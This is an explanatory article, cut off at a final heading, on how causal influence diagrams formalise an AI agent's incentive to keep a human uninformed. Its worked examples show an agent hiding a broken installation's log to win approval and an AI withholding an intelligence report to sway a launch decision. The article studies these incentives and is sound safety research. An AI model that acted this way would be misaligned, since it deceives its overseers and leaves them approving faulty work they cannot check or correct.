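# Agent incentives to keep a human uninformed in causal influence diagrams

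## What does a causal influence diagram show about an agent and the human it works with?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph that describes a decision. Its nodes are variables that represent facts about the world, an agent's choices and the agent's rewards. Its arrows represent causal influence, and an arrow into a choice marks something the agent observes before choosing. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out from a task's structure what a system trained to do well at it would have reason to do. A system that works with a person might have reason to control what she sees, and in particular to keep her from seeing something.

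Influence diagrams began in decision analysis as a way to help people make hard choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them instead to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems that optimise an objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies causal influence diagrams to honesty, using them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

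### Causal models and interventions

CIDs build on the structural causal model, a formalism due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The variables that the modeller describes are *endogenous*. Everything left out of the description goes into *exogenous* variables, which carry all the randomness. Each endogenous variable V has a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from its own exogenous variable:

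$$V = f^V(\mathbf{Pa}^V, \mathcal{E}^V)$$

These functions and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables together determine the probability of every combination of values. The arrows never form a loop, and in the work discussed here the exogenous variables are mutually independent.

Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, explains interventions with an example from Pearl. The season influences whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Sprinkler and rain both influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, and so about the chance of rain, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the season, even though the pavement gets just as wet. Switching it on is an intervention, written do(sprinkler = on), which replaces the function that normally sets the sprinkler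 with the constant "on" and leaves every other function unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from season to sprinkler. A *soft* intervention substitutes a different function instead of a constant.

The functions can also be used to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the pavement would have been dry if the sprinkler had been off, given that it was in fact wet. The calculation updates the distribution over the exogenous variables using the observed facts, applies the intervention, and computes the result. This matters because several formal definitions of incentive are counterfactual, and probabilities attached to the arrows would not generally be enough to answer counterfactual questions.

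### Adding a decision-maker

A CID divides the endogenous variables into three types. *Chance* variables describe the environment. The agent sets the *decision* variables. *Utility* variables are real-valued and have no outgoing arrows, and the agent tries to maximize their expected sum. An arrow into a decision is an *information link*. If a variable has no information link to a decision, the agent makes that decision without observing that variable, though it may be able to infer something about it from what it does observe.

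The graph alone contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds them by specifying a function for every variable except the decisions, and a distribution over the exogenous variables. The agent provides the decision's function, called a *policy*, which assigns a choice to each combination of observations, possibly with some randomness. With a policy, every variable has a function, so the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model and interventions have their usual meaning.

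Everitt and colleagues use a content recommender to show what adding a policy to the model does. The system chooses political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect her clicks, which are the system's utility. The model doesn't determine how often she clicks until the system has a policy. With a policy, the model can be used to calculate both how often she clicks and counterfactuals, such as how often she would click on the posts she actually gets if her opinions were those that apolitical posts would have produced.

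An *optimal* policy achieves the highest possible expected utility. Because there are often several optimal policies, Everitt and colleagues define the incentives they introduce by what holds under *all* of them. Behavior that only some optimal policies share is a poor basis for predicting what a well-trained system will do.

### The installation example

In an example constructed for this reference, an AI agent has installed a piece of software, and a human must approve or reject the installation.

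- **X** is a chance variable, the state of the installation. It works with probability 0.8 and is broken with probability 0.2.
- **A** is the agent's decision. The agent sees X and then shows or hides the log.
- **O** is the log as the human sees it. If the agent shows it, it reads "works" or "broken", and correctly. If the agent hides it, it is blank.
- **H** is the human's decision. She sees O, and nothing else, and approves or rejects.
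- **U_H** is her utility: 1 for approving a working installation, −2 for approving a broken one, 0 for rejecting.
- **U_A** is the agent's utility: 1 if she approves, 0 if she rejects.

The important path runs from the agent's choice to the log, then to the human's choice, and then to the agent's reward. Three missing arrows are just as important. There is no arrow from X to H, so the human cannot inspect the installation herself. There is no arrow from X to U_A, so the agent's reward does not depend directly on whether the software works. There is also no arrow from A to U_A, so hiding the log affects the agent's reward only through what the human then does.

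Whether the human should approve can depend on numbers that the graph does not show. An uninformed human who approves everything expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, more than the 0 she gets by rejecting. If the penalty for approving a broken installation rises from 2 to 5, her expected payoff falls to −0.2 and she should reject, although the graph is the same. Everitt and colleagues count this as both a strength and a weakness of the method. Conclusions from the graph hold even when nobody knows the quantities, but the graph does not show which of two incentives is stronger. The modeller also has to know the causal relationships, which is easier when they follow from the design of the system and its objective. The diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

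### Two deciders

The installation example has two deciders and two utilities, so it is strictly speaking a game. The graphical treatment of games goes back to *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001). In its opening example, Alice is considering building a patio and wants an ocean view from it, so she considers poisoning the tree in her neighbour Bob's yard that blocks the view. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is getting sick and can pay for a tree doctor. The diagram has an arrow to Bob's decision from the tree's sickness but not from the poisoning. The human with the log is in much the same position, since she sees a trace of what the agent did and has to act on it.

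Games more commonly appear as trees that branch at every move, and a tree can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Koller and Milch describe a road along which n landowners build in turn, each seeing only the plots just to the north. Their diagram grows in proportion to n, while any game tree for the same situation grows exponentially. (For very lopsided games the advantage can go the other way.)

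A multi-agent influence diagram only has to get the probabilities right. Its arrows between chance variables need not be causal. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, add the requirement that the arrows also give the right answers under interventions, and call the result a *causal game*. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of Pearl's causation and game theory, which is generous given that gap. Hammond and colleagues arrange the whole family by the number of agents and by the hardest kind of question each model can answer:

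| Hardest question | No agent | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes with what? | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
| What happens if someone intervenes? | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| What would have happened? | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

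In a game, a policy's value depends on what the other agents do, so no policy is optimal by itself. A policy is a *best response* if no other policy does better against the other agents' policies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others.

In the installation example, the agent has four deterministic policies and the human has eight. The table below includes two of the human's policies, a lenient one that approves unless the log reads "broken" and a strict one that approves only if the log reads "works". They differ only when the log is blank. Each cell gives the agent's expected utility, then the human's.

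| Agent's policy | Lenient human | Strict human |
|---|---|---|
| Always show | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Hide only if broken | 1, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Hide only if working | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Always hide | 1, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

"Always show" with the strict human is a Nash equilibrium. She makes no mistakes, so she cannot improve on 0.8, and the agent cannot get more than 0.8 from her by hiding logs. "Always show" with the lenient human is not an equilibrium, because the agent would gain by hiding the broken installations. "Always hide" with the lenient human is an equilibrium. Every log is blank, she gets 0.4 by approving a blank log, and the agent already gets the most it can.

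It is not unusual for one graph to have several equilibria. Fox works through a hiring game in which a worker knows whether he is hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university, and a firm sees only whether he went. When the two temperaments are equally likely, there are three kinds of equilibrium: the worker never goes, always goes, or goes half the time if hard-working and never if lazy. His expected payoff is 5 in the first, 3.5 in the second and 4 in the third. The graph and payoffs do not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

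Interventions also need more care in a game, because people may change their policies when they hear of one. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made after the agents have chosen their policies from those made before, which the agents know about. Suppose a fault blanks every log whatever the agent does, written do(O = blank). If the human has already settled on the strict policy, she rejects everything, and both she and the agent get 0. If she hears of the fault before settling on a policy, she works out that approving is worth 0.4 and approves everything, and the agent gets 1.

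### Fixing the human's policy

Most theorems about incentives in these graphs cover a single decision. Everitt and colleagues restrict their results to this case, and cite earlier work that reduces problems with several decisions to one by filling in policies for the later ones. The same step is possible in a game because, as Koller and Milch observed, a rule for making a decision has the same mathematical form as the probabilities attached to a chance variable. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) apply this to any subset of the decisions in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. When some of the agents have fixed policies, their decisions become chance variables in a smaller game.

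Applying a single-decision theorem to the installation example requires first specifying how the human behaves. If she is lenient, H becomes a chance variable that depends on O, and her utility stays in the graph but outside the sum that the agent maximises. The result is a CID with one decision, in which the path from A through O and H to U_A is intact. The lenient column shows that all the agent's optimal policies hide the log when the installation is broken and may either hide or show it when the installation works. If she is strict instead, all optimal policies show the log when the installation works, and the agent does equally well by hiding or showing it when the installation is broken.

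The arrows are the same in both cases, so much of any conclusion about hiding comes from the assumption about the human. Fixing her policy also means that she cannot grow suspicious. This is a reasonable model of a reviewer with a settled habit, but a poor one of a reviewer who would change her habit once blank logs became common.

### What the human believes

The installation graph has variables for what the human sees and does, but none for what she believes. What she should infer from a blank log depends on the agent's policy, which is not in the graph either. A blank log leaves the probability that the installation works at 0.8 if the agent hides every log, but means that the installation is certainly broken if the agent hides only the logs of broken installations. To say that the agent gave her a false belief, or meant to, we need a further definition, such as one that lets us infer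 belief from behaviour.

Standard games on graphs also assume that all players have correct beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop that assumption, and their example resembles the installation. An AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low ones otherwise, and it can report them truthfully or not. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if she does not. The human can see its capabilities and is testing its honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to her, and deploying a dishonest one is worth −5. The system wrongly believes that she sees only its report and that she wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system, which would be worth −5 to her. In the game it believes it is playing, always reporting low capabilities is part of an equilibrium, because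 deploying on a report that carries no information is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the human. In the real game, if a highly capable system reports low capabilities, the human sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy it. The system's policy of always reporting low capabilities and the human's policy of deploying only honest systems are not an equilibrium of either graph. To represent the situation, Foxabbott and colleagues need a collection of graphs, with a record of which graph each player believes in and which graph it thinks the other player believes in.

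## When is an observation worth something to the human?

Hiding the log leaves the human worse off only if seeing it would have improved her decision. Decision analysts measure this improvement as the *value of information*, the gain in a decision-maker's best attainable expected utility from observing a variable before choosing. Ronald Howard introduced the measure in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He wanted it to account for an event's consequences as well as its probability, whereas Claude Shannon's theory of communication considers only probability. In Shannon's sense, news of losing everything on the stock market carries the same information as news of having whale steak for supper if the two are equally likely.

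His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and its competitors' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. A bid of b wins with probability 1 − b/2 and then earns b − 1/2 on average, so the best bid is 5/4 and the expected profit is 27/96. Now suppose a clairvoyant tells the company its cost, p, before it bids. The best bid becomes 1 + p/2 and the expected profit rises to 28/96, so the clairvoyant's help is worth 1/96. The same calculation for the competitors' lowest bid gives 27/96. Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the two separate values added together. No real investigation of the company's costs can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, so 1/96 is also the most the company should pay anyone to look into them. (Strictly, as *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes,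 a difference in money only approximates the value of information. The definitions below use differences in utility.)

### What the log is worth

For a decision D and a variable X, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, write the value of information as a difference between two maxima:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = V^{*}_{\text{link}} - V^{*}_{\text{no link}}$$

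The first V* is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in the model with an information link from X to D, and the second is the same quantity in the otherwise identical model without that link. An observation that the decider already has is *material* if removing its link would lower the highest expected utility she can reach. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a bet that pays 1 for calling a coin flip correctly. The decider gets 1 if she sees the coin first and 0.5 on average if she has to guess, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

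The value of an observation is never negative for a single decision-maker. She can ignore what she sees, so every policy she could follow without the observation is still available with it, and having more policies to choose from can't make the best one worse. This argument assumes that nothing else changes when she gets the observation. Other players may change their policies, however, and in some games information hurts the player who gets it.

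To apply the definition to the installation, we fix the agent's policy, which makes A a chance variable and leaves the human as the only decision-maker. Suppose the agent always shows the log. If the human could not see it, her best policy would be to approve everything, for an expected utility of 0.4. With the log, she approves the working installations and rejects the broken ones, which raises her expected utility to 0.8, so the log is worth 0.4 to her.

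More generally, if the installation works with probability p and approving a broken one carries a penalty of c, the log is worth the smaller of (1 − p)c and p. The first is the expected loss it prevents if the human would otherwise approve everything, and the second is the expected benefit it adds if the human would otherwise reject everything. With p = 0.8, raising the penalty from 2 to 5 raises the value of the log from 0.4 to 0.8.

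An observation can be informative but worth nothing to the human. Suppose the log is right only 60% of the time. When it reads "broken", the probability that the installation is broken rises from 0.2 to about 0.27. With a penalty of 2, she should approve if that probability is below one third, so she approves whatever the log reads and would do equally well without it.

The value also depends on the agent's policy. If the agent hides every log, access to the log is worth nothing. If it hides only the logs of broken installations, access is still worth the full 0.4 to a human who knows this, because a blank log then means a broken installation. The lenient human gains none of that 0.4 because she approves blank logs. Value of information compares the human's best policy with the observation to her best policy without it, so it can exceed what she actually gains.

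### d-separation

Sometimes we can tell from the graph alone that an observation has no value. The test uses *d-separation*, a rule for determining whether one variable can carry information about another, given what the decider already knows.

Pearl's sprinkler graph, which runs from the season through sprinkler and rain to a wet and slippery pavement, contains all the cases. Evidence can pass along a path both with and against the arrows. Whether it gets past an intermediate variable depends on how the arrows meet there:

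- **Chain** (rain → wet → slippery). Observing the middle variable blocks the path. To someone who knows that the pavement is wet, its being slippery is no further evidence of rain.
- **Fork** (sprinkler ← season → rain). Observing the middle variable blocks this path too. The sprinkler is evidence about the rain to someone who does not know the season, but not to someone who knows it and has not seen the pavement.
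- **Collider** (sprinkler → wet ← rain). The path stays closed until someone observes the middle variable or something downstream of it. Someone who knows the season and sees a wet pavement can become more confident of rain by finding the sprinkler off.

A set of observed variables d-separates two others if it leaves no open path between them. The two are then independent given the observed variables in every model with that graph. If a path remains open, they are dependent in at least one such model.

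### Requisite observations

An observation X is *nonrequisite* for a decision D if the decision and the decider's other observations d-separate X from every utility that D can influence:

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

Here **Pa**^D is the set of observations available at D, and **U**^D is the set of utilities downstream of D. An observation that fails this condition is *requisite*.

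*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to keep a person fit. The best intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from that count. The step count is requisite, but the distance estimate is nonrequisite because its only connection with fitness is through the step count, which the system already has. Similarly, a summary based only on the log is nonrequisite for a human who has the log, though it could be valuable to a human who does not.

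The same test works for variables that the decider does not observe. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) defines a graph as *admitting* value of information for X if X has positive value of information in some model with that graph. It proves that a single-decision diagram admits value of information for X exactly when X is requisite in the graph with the link from X to D included.

Earlier researchers had proved one direction. If X is nonrequisite then, given the decider's choice and her other observations, X is independent of every utility she can influence. The same choice is therefore best whatever the value of X, so she can ignore X.

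The other direction is harder to prove because an open path only guarantees dependence in some model, and dependence is not enough, as in the unreliable log example. The proof has to construct a model in which X is valuable. If the open path has no colliders, this model is essentially the coin bet. A random bit is passed along the path to X and to the utility, and the decider scores 1 by matching it. If the path has colliders, each one records whether two random bits differ, so the decider needs X to decode the others.

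An encrypted log would work the same way. Suppose the key is a fair coin flip, and the log shows only whether the state of the installation matches the key. Neither the key nor the log alone is evidence about the state, but together they determine it. In the graph, the log is a collider between the key and the state, and the human observes the log, so the key is requisite. The key is worth 0.4 to her, and an agent that withheld it would leave her exactly as uninformed as one that withheld the log.

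*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) shows that the positions of variables in the diagram can sometimes also be used to rank observations by their value. In the installation example, the installation's state X and the human's choice together d-separate the log from her utility, so seeing X is worth at least as much to her as seeing the log, whatever the probabilities and utilities are.

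So far this covers only one decision, but a real reviewer makes many. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for several decisions by the same decider, provided she can choose the best rule for each without knowing which rules she followed earlier. A decider who remembers all her past decisions and observations meets this condition. The test removes nonrequisite links one at a time, because removing one can make another nonrequisite.

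Forgetful deciders are harder to analyse. In one of Carey and colleagues' examples, a decider sees a coin and makes a first decision, then must make a second decision that matches the coin when she can no longer see it. If she can see her first decision, she can use it to record how the coin landed and score 1 instead of 0.5. A known test identifies some worthless observations in graphs like this, but whether it finds every one that could be identified from the graph is an open question.

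### Response incentives

A decider may value information that she has no way of getting. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point to a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. The pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude, but cannot respond to it. To pick out the variables that do shape decisions, they define the *response incentive*. A variable has one if every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on that variable. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is an intervention do(X = x) and a setting ε of the exogenous variables such that

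$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

where D_x is the decision that the policy makes under the intervention.

The graphical test first deletes the information links from all nonrequisite observations to produce the *minimal reduction* of the graph. At least one optimal policy uses only the remaining links. A single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. A path in the original graph is not enough, because it may reach the decision only through an observation that the decider can ignore without losing expected utility.

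Everitt and colleagues use a grade-prediction example to show that value of information and response incentives don't always occur together. A university trains a model to predict new students' grades, and the model's utility is its accuracy. In the example, race influences which high school a student attends, the high school influences the quality of education, and education influences the grade. Gender influences none of these. The model sees each student's gender and high school.

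Gender is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction drops its link and there can be no response incentive on it. Giving the model a student's race would not improve its predictions, because it already has the high school as an input, and the high school blocks the path from race to grade. But race still has a path to the prediction through the high school, and the link from high school to prediction is requisite. All optimal predictors may therefore respond to race. If the student's race had been different, she might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exactly when every optimal policy is *counterfactually unfair*, meaning that changing the attribute would change some decisions.

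If the university stops giving the model each student's high school, both answers reverse. Adding race as an input could now improve the predictions, but without that input they can no longer respond to race.

The same holds for the installation. When the agent always shows the log, the human's decision responds to X, because breaking a working installation would change the log to "broken" and she would reject it instead of approving it. Inspecting the installation herself would tell her nothing new. When the agent always hides the log, she sees a blank whether the installation works or not, so her decision cannot respond to X, but an inspection would be worth 0.4.

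| Variable and situation | Would observing it directly help? | Does the decision respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Race, model sees high school | Never | Possibly |
| Race, model does not see high school | Possibly | Never |
| Installation's state, log always shown | No | Yes |
| Installation's state, log always hidden | Yes, by 0.4 | No |

The entries for race follow from the graphs alone, but those for the installation also depend on the agent's policy, because the human's graph is the same in both cases and admits value of information and a response incentive for X.

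When the agent always shows the log, the human's decision also responds to the agent's choice, A. If she approves when the log is blank, hiding the log of a broken installation turns a rejection into an approval. If she rejects when the log is blank, hiding the log of a working installation turns an approval into a rejection. She has to do one or the other, so no optimal policy makes her indifferent to whether the agent shows the log.

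### The agent's stake in the log

Value of information applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decider's own choice. The calorie system cannot observe the person's resulting fitness before making its recommendation, because fitness depends partly on the recommendation, and an arrow from fitness back to the recommendation would create a loop. The log is also downstream of the agent's choice to show or hide it, so it has no value of information for the agent. Value of control and instrumental control incentives apply to downstream variables instead.

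The value to the agent of the human seeing the log is the resulting change in the agent's utility. It is separate from the value to the human and can be negative. If approving a broken installation lowers the human's utility by 2, she approves everything when she never sees the log, and the agent gets 1. If she sees every log, the agent gets 0.8, so it loses 0.2 from an observation that is worth 0.4 to her. If approving a broken installation instead lowers her utility by 5, she rejects everything without the log, and the agent gains 0.8 from her seeing it.

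## When does an agent have an incentive to control what the human sees?

An agent that could write the log would have more power over the human than one that can only show or hide it. Whether the agent would benefit from the extra power depends on how the human interprets the log. *Value of control* measures how much a decision-maker would gain from such power.

### Value of control

A variable X has positive value of control if the decider could raise the best attainable expected utility by also choosing how X behaves. The condition that Everitt and colleagues give amounts to

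$$V^{*} < \max_{g} V^{*}_{g}$$

where V* is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in the model as it stands, and V*_g is the same quantity after a soft intervention g on X that leaves its inputs the same.

The strict human approves only if the log reads "works". The agent gets at most 0.8 from her, because it cannot make the log of a broken installation read "works". If it could write the log, it would print "works" every time and get 1, so the log's value of control is 0.2. The lenient human approves unless the log reads "broken", so the agent already gets 1 by hiding the logs of broken installations. Being able to write the log would not increase this, so the log's value of control is zero, even though the agent's reward depends on what she sees.

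In a single-decision diagram, control over X can have positive value for the agent exactly when the minimal reduction (the graph without the information links that the agent can ignore) has a directed path from X to a utility. Such control can help the agent either because X affects the utility other than through the decision, or because X can be made to carry better information to the agent. In the grade-prediction example, gender can affect the model's accuracy only through the prediction, along a link that the minimal reduction removes, so control over gender would have no value for the predictor.

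The criterion can hold for variables that the agent cannot change. In the content recommender, it holds for the opinions the user held before she saw any posts. The system might well get more clicks if it could choose those opinions, but no post it shows can change them.

### Instrumental control incentives

To predict what an agent will do, we need to know which variables it can use its own decision to control, and whether doing so affects its utility. Everitt and colleagues combine these two conditions in a nested counterfactual:

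$$\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } x = X_d(\varepsilon)$$

Here 𝒰 is the sum of the agent's utilities. The left-hand side is the utility the agent would get if it made its actual choice, but X took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d. The exogenous variables ε stay the same throughout.

Suppose the installation is broken and the human is lenient. The agent's optimal choice is to hide the log, which gives it a utility of 1. If the agent had instead chosen d = "show", the log would have read "broken". If we set the log to "broken" but keep the agent's choice at "hide", the human rejects the installation and the agent gets 0.

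There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X in a decision context **pa**^D (a particular set of observed values) if, for all optimal policies π*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, \pi^*] \neq \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, \pi^*]$$

The natural reading is that the two sides must differ for at least one alternative d. With the lenient human, the agent has this incentive on the log when the installation is broken, because the two sides are 0 and 1. It has no such incentive when the installation works, because the human approves whether the log is blank or reads "works".

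In this example, the nested counterfactual gives the same answer as comparing the two choices, because the agent's choice affects its reward only through the log. Suppose instead that hiding a log also reduces the agent's reward by 0.3. With a broken installation, the agent gets 0.7 by hiding the log and 0 by showing it, a difference of 0.7. In the nested counterfactual, the agent still receives the penalty for hiding, but the log reads "broken", so its reward is −0.3. The effect through the log is therefore 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1. If the penalty is 1.5, the agent shows the log but still has an instrumental control incentive on it, because a blank log without the penalty would have given it a reward of 1 instead of 0.

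A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect any utility, so the two sides of the definition are equal and there is no incentive. Conversely, for any graph with such a path, Everitt and colleagues construct a model that has the incentive. This graphical test does not require the minimal reduction, because a path from the only decision cannot lead back into it.

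The installation's state passes the test for value of control but fails this one, since the agent cannot repair or break the software. The log and the human's choice pass both. In the recommender, the user's opinions after she sees the posts also pass this test. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may click more predictably, so the system could do better by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. They also interpret the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI system would manipulate its overseer as a concern about an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

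An agent has no instrumental control incentive on the human's confusion if that confusion has no path to the agent's utility, even if every optimal policy leaves her confused as a side effect.

### Four reasons to care about a decision

All of this takes the human's policy as fixed. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, worked with the whole game instead. They wanted to know what has to be true of a multi-agent influence diagram for an agent to care about a decision at all, in the sense that some two choices give it different expected utilities after some observation. They found four patterns:

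- *Direct effect*. The agent's choice affects its own utility without going through another agent's decision.
- *Manipulation*. The agent changes what another agent stands to gain, so that she makes a choice it prefers. An employer who offers more money for hard work does this.
- *Signalling*. The agent has information that matters to another agent's utility, and its choice conveys that information to her.
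- *Revealing/denying*. The agent's choice lets information through to another agent or keeps it from her.

The installation example involves no direct effect, because the agent is rewarded only for what the human does. It involves no manipulation in this sense either, because the agent cannot change what the human gains by approving a working installation or loses by approving a broken one. Hiding the log falls under the last two patterns in Pfeffer and Gal's scheme, although people would ordinarily call it manipulation.

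Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, turned the patterns into tests that a computer can run on a graph. For an agent A and another agent B, revealing/denying requires three paths:

1. a directed path from A's decision to B's decision, with no other decision on it;
2. a directed path from B's decision to A's utility;
3. a path from A's decision to B's utility that starts along an arrow out of A's decision, contains a collider, and is open given what B observes.

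If the second or third path passes through further decisions, those decisions must take part in some reasoning pattern themselves.

In the installation example, the three paths are A → O → H, H → U_A, and A → O ← X → U_H. The log O is a collider on the third path because its contents depend on both the agent's choice and the installation, and the path is open because the human observes the log. The first two paths give the agent a way and a reason to influence the human. The third means it can do so by changing what she learns about something that matters to her.

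None of the three paths requires the agent to know anything about the installation. If we delete the arrow from X to A, the agent must choose without observing X and can no longer signal, but it can still reveal or deny.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) analyses such a game. An AI system in a nuclear command chain can pass an intelligence report to a human or withhold it, without knowing what the report says. The probability that the report predicts an incoming attack is p. The human gets 1 if she launches when an attack is coming or holds fire when none is, and −1 otherwise. The AI gets 1 if she holds fire and −1 if she launches.

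The AI reveals the report if p is above 0.5, because a human without it launches, and withholds it if p is below 0.5, because without it she holds fire. At p = 0.7, the AI expects −0.4 from revealing the report and −1 from withholding it. At p = 0.3, it expects 0.4 from revealing it and 1 from withholding it. The report is worth 0.6 to the human in both cases.

An agent can also have a reason to influence what it will itself know later. Antos and Pfeffer give the example of an employer who hires the same worker twice without knowing whether he is a good or bad type. A very high first offer could get hard work out of both types, so she would learn little about which type he is. A moderate offer risks worse work in the first round but may reveal his type, which she can use in making the second offer.

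### What the completeness theorem assumes

Pfeffer and Gal proved that the list of patterns is complete, so an agent whose decision takes part in none of them has no reason to prefer one choice to another. If one of the patterns is present, the agent has such a reason for some values of the probabilities and utilities, though not necessarily for the actual ones.

The theorem assumes that all agents play *well-distinguishing* strategies, meaning that their choices don't depend on information that makes no difference to them. Every game has a Nash equilibrium in such strategies, so the assumption never rules out all equilibria. It does matter in Antos and Pfeffer's example, where player A sees a card that is high, medium or low and tells player B which it is, truthfully or not. B wins $10 for guessing the card correctly. A gets $10, $5 or $2 if B guesses high, medium or low respectively, whatever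 the card is. Since the card makes no difference to A's payoff, a well-distinguishing A does not base his message on it. B therefore ignores the message, and A has no reason to prefer one message to another. The log is different because its contents depend on the installation even if the agent's choice does not.

The assumption fails when the human responds to irrelevant things. Suppose the agent, without seeing the installation, also picks the colour of a banner above the log, and the human tends to approve when the banner is green. The banner has nothing to do with whether the software works, so no reasoning pattern applies to the choice of colour, but the choice still matters to the agent. The instrumental control incentive covers this case because, with the human's habit held fixed, a path runs from the choice of colour through the banner and her decision to the agent's reward. Antos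 and Pfeffer themselves doubt that people reliably ignore signals that shouldn't matter to them.

Their main addition was an algorithm that uses the patterns to simplify games. It replaces each decision that isn't part of any pattern with a random choice and deletes the arrows into it. It then deletes information links that the remaining deciders can ignore, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result does not depend on the order of deletion, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the graph. Any Nash equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original when the removed deciders choose at random. The card game also has a third player, who sees the card and tries to match B's guess. B sees his choice before she guesses. The algorithm reduces this game's tree, which has 27 endpoints, to two trees with 9 each.

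The algorithm can also list every pattern in a game. Hammond and colleagues later implemented the patterns in their open-source software for multi-agent influence diagrams. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extended the completeness result to games in which players have private information or disagree about what game they are playing. In one application, an intelligence agency knows it has either no traitors or exactly two. Analysts pass summaries to their superiors, and the agency should worry most about those whose positions give them opportunities for manipulation, signalling or revealing/denying. It can identify these analysts without knowing exact utilities.

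However, the list of patterns does not include their size, and "revealing/denying" covers opposite behaviours. The graph of the nuclear game is the same whether the AI passes on the report or withholds it.

### An incentive without a direction

The instrumental control incentive has the same limitation. We can see this by comparing the original agent with one that has the same utility as the human, in the case where the installation is broken and the human is lenient.

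| What the agent maximises | Hide the log | Show the log | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own utility, U_A | 1 | 0 | Hide |
| The human's utility, U_H | −2 | 0 | Show |

The first agent hides the log to keep the human from rejecting a broken installation. It gets 1, but would have got 0 with the log as it would have been if shown. The second agent shows the log to make sure that she rejects a broken installation. It gets 0, but would have got −2 with the log as it would have been if hidden. The two sides of the definition differ for both agents, so both have an instrumental control incentive on the log.

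Replacing "not equal" with "less than" in the definition wouldn't distinguish the two agents. The counterfactual log lowers the first agent's utility from 1 to 0 and the second's from 0 to −2, because each agent already uses the log in the way that suits it best. The direction of the change in an agent's utility doesn't show whether the human ends up knowing more or less. To determine that, we need a way to compare her observations.

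### Comparing observations

The usual comparison is an order due to the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if the second can be produced by adding noise to the first. If O is the first signal, O′ the second and X the state of the world, this means that there are probabilities κ, which do not depend on X, such that

$$P(o' \mid x) = \sum_{o} \kappa(o' \mid o)\,P(o \mid x)$$

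for every state x and every value o′ of the second signal. O is *more informative* if this works in one direction but not in the other. Someone with a correct log can produce a log that is right 60% of the time by flipping each reading with probability 0.4. She can produce a blank log by erasing the reading. Nobody can recover the correct reading from either.

Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one signal is at least as informative as another, in this sense, exactly when every decision-maker can do at least as well with the first, whatever her prior beliefs and utilities. The order therefore does not depend on who reads the log. A 60% log is more informative than a blank one, even though it was worth nothing to a reviewer who loses 2 by approving a broken installation. If she lost 3 instead, she would reject after a reading of "broken", and the log would be worth 0.04 to her.

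Many pairs of signals can't be ranked. If one log records only disk errors and another only network errors, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, neither log can be produced from the other. The order then can't be used to judge whether an agent that swaps one log for the other leaves the human less informed.

### A working definition

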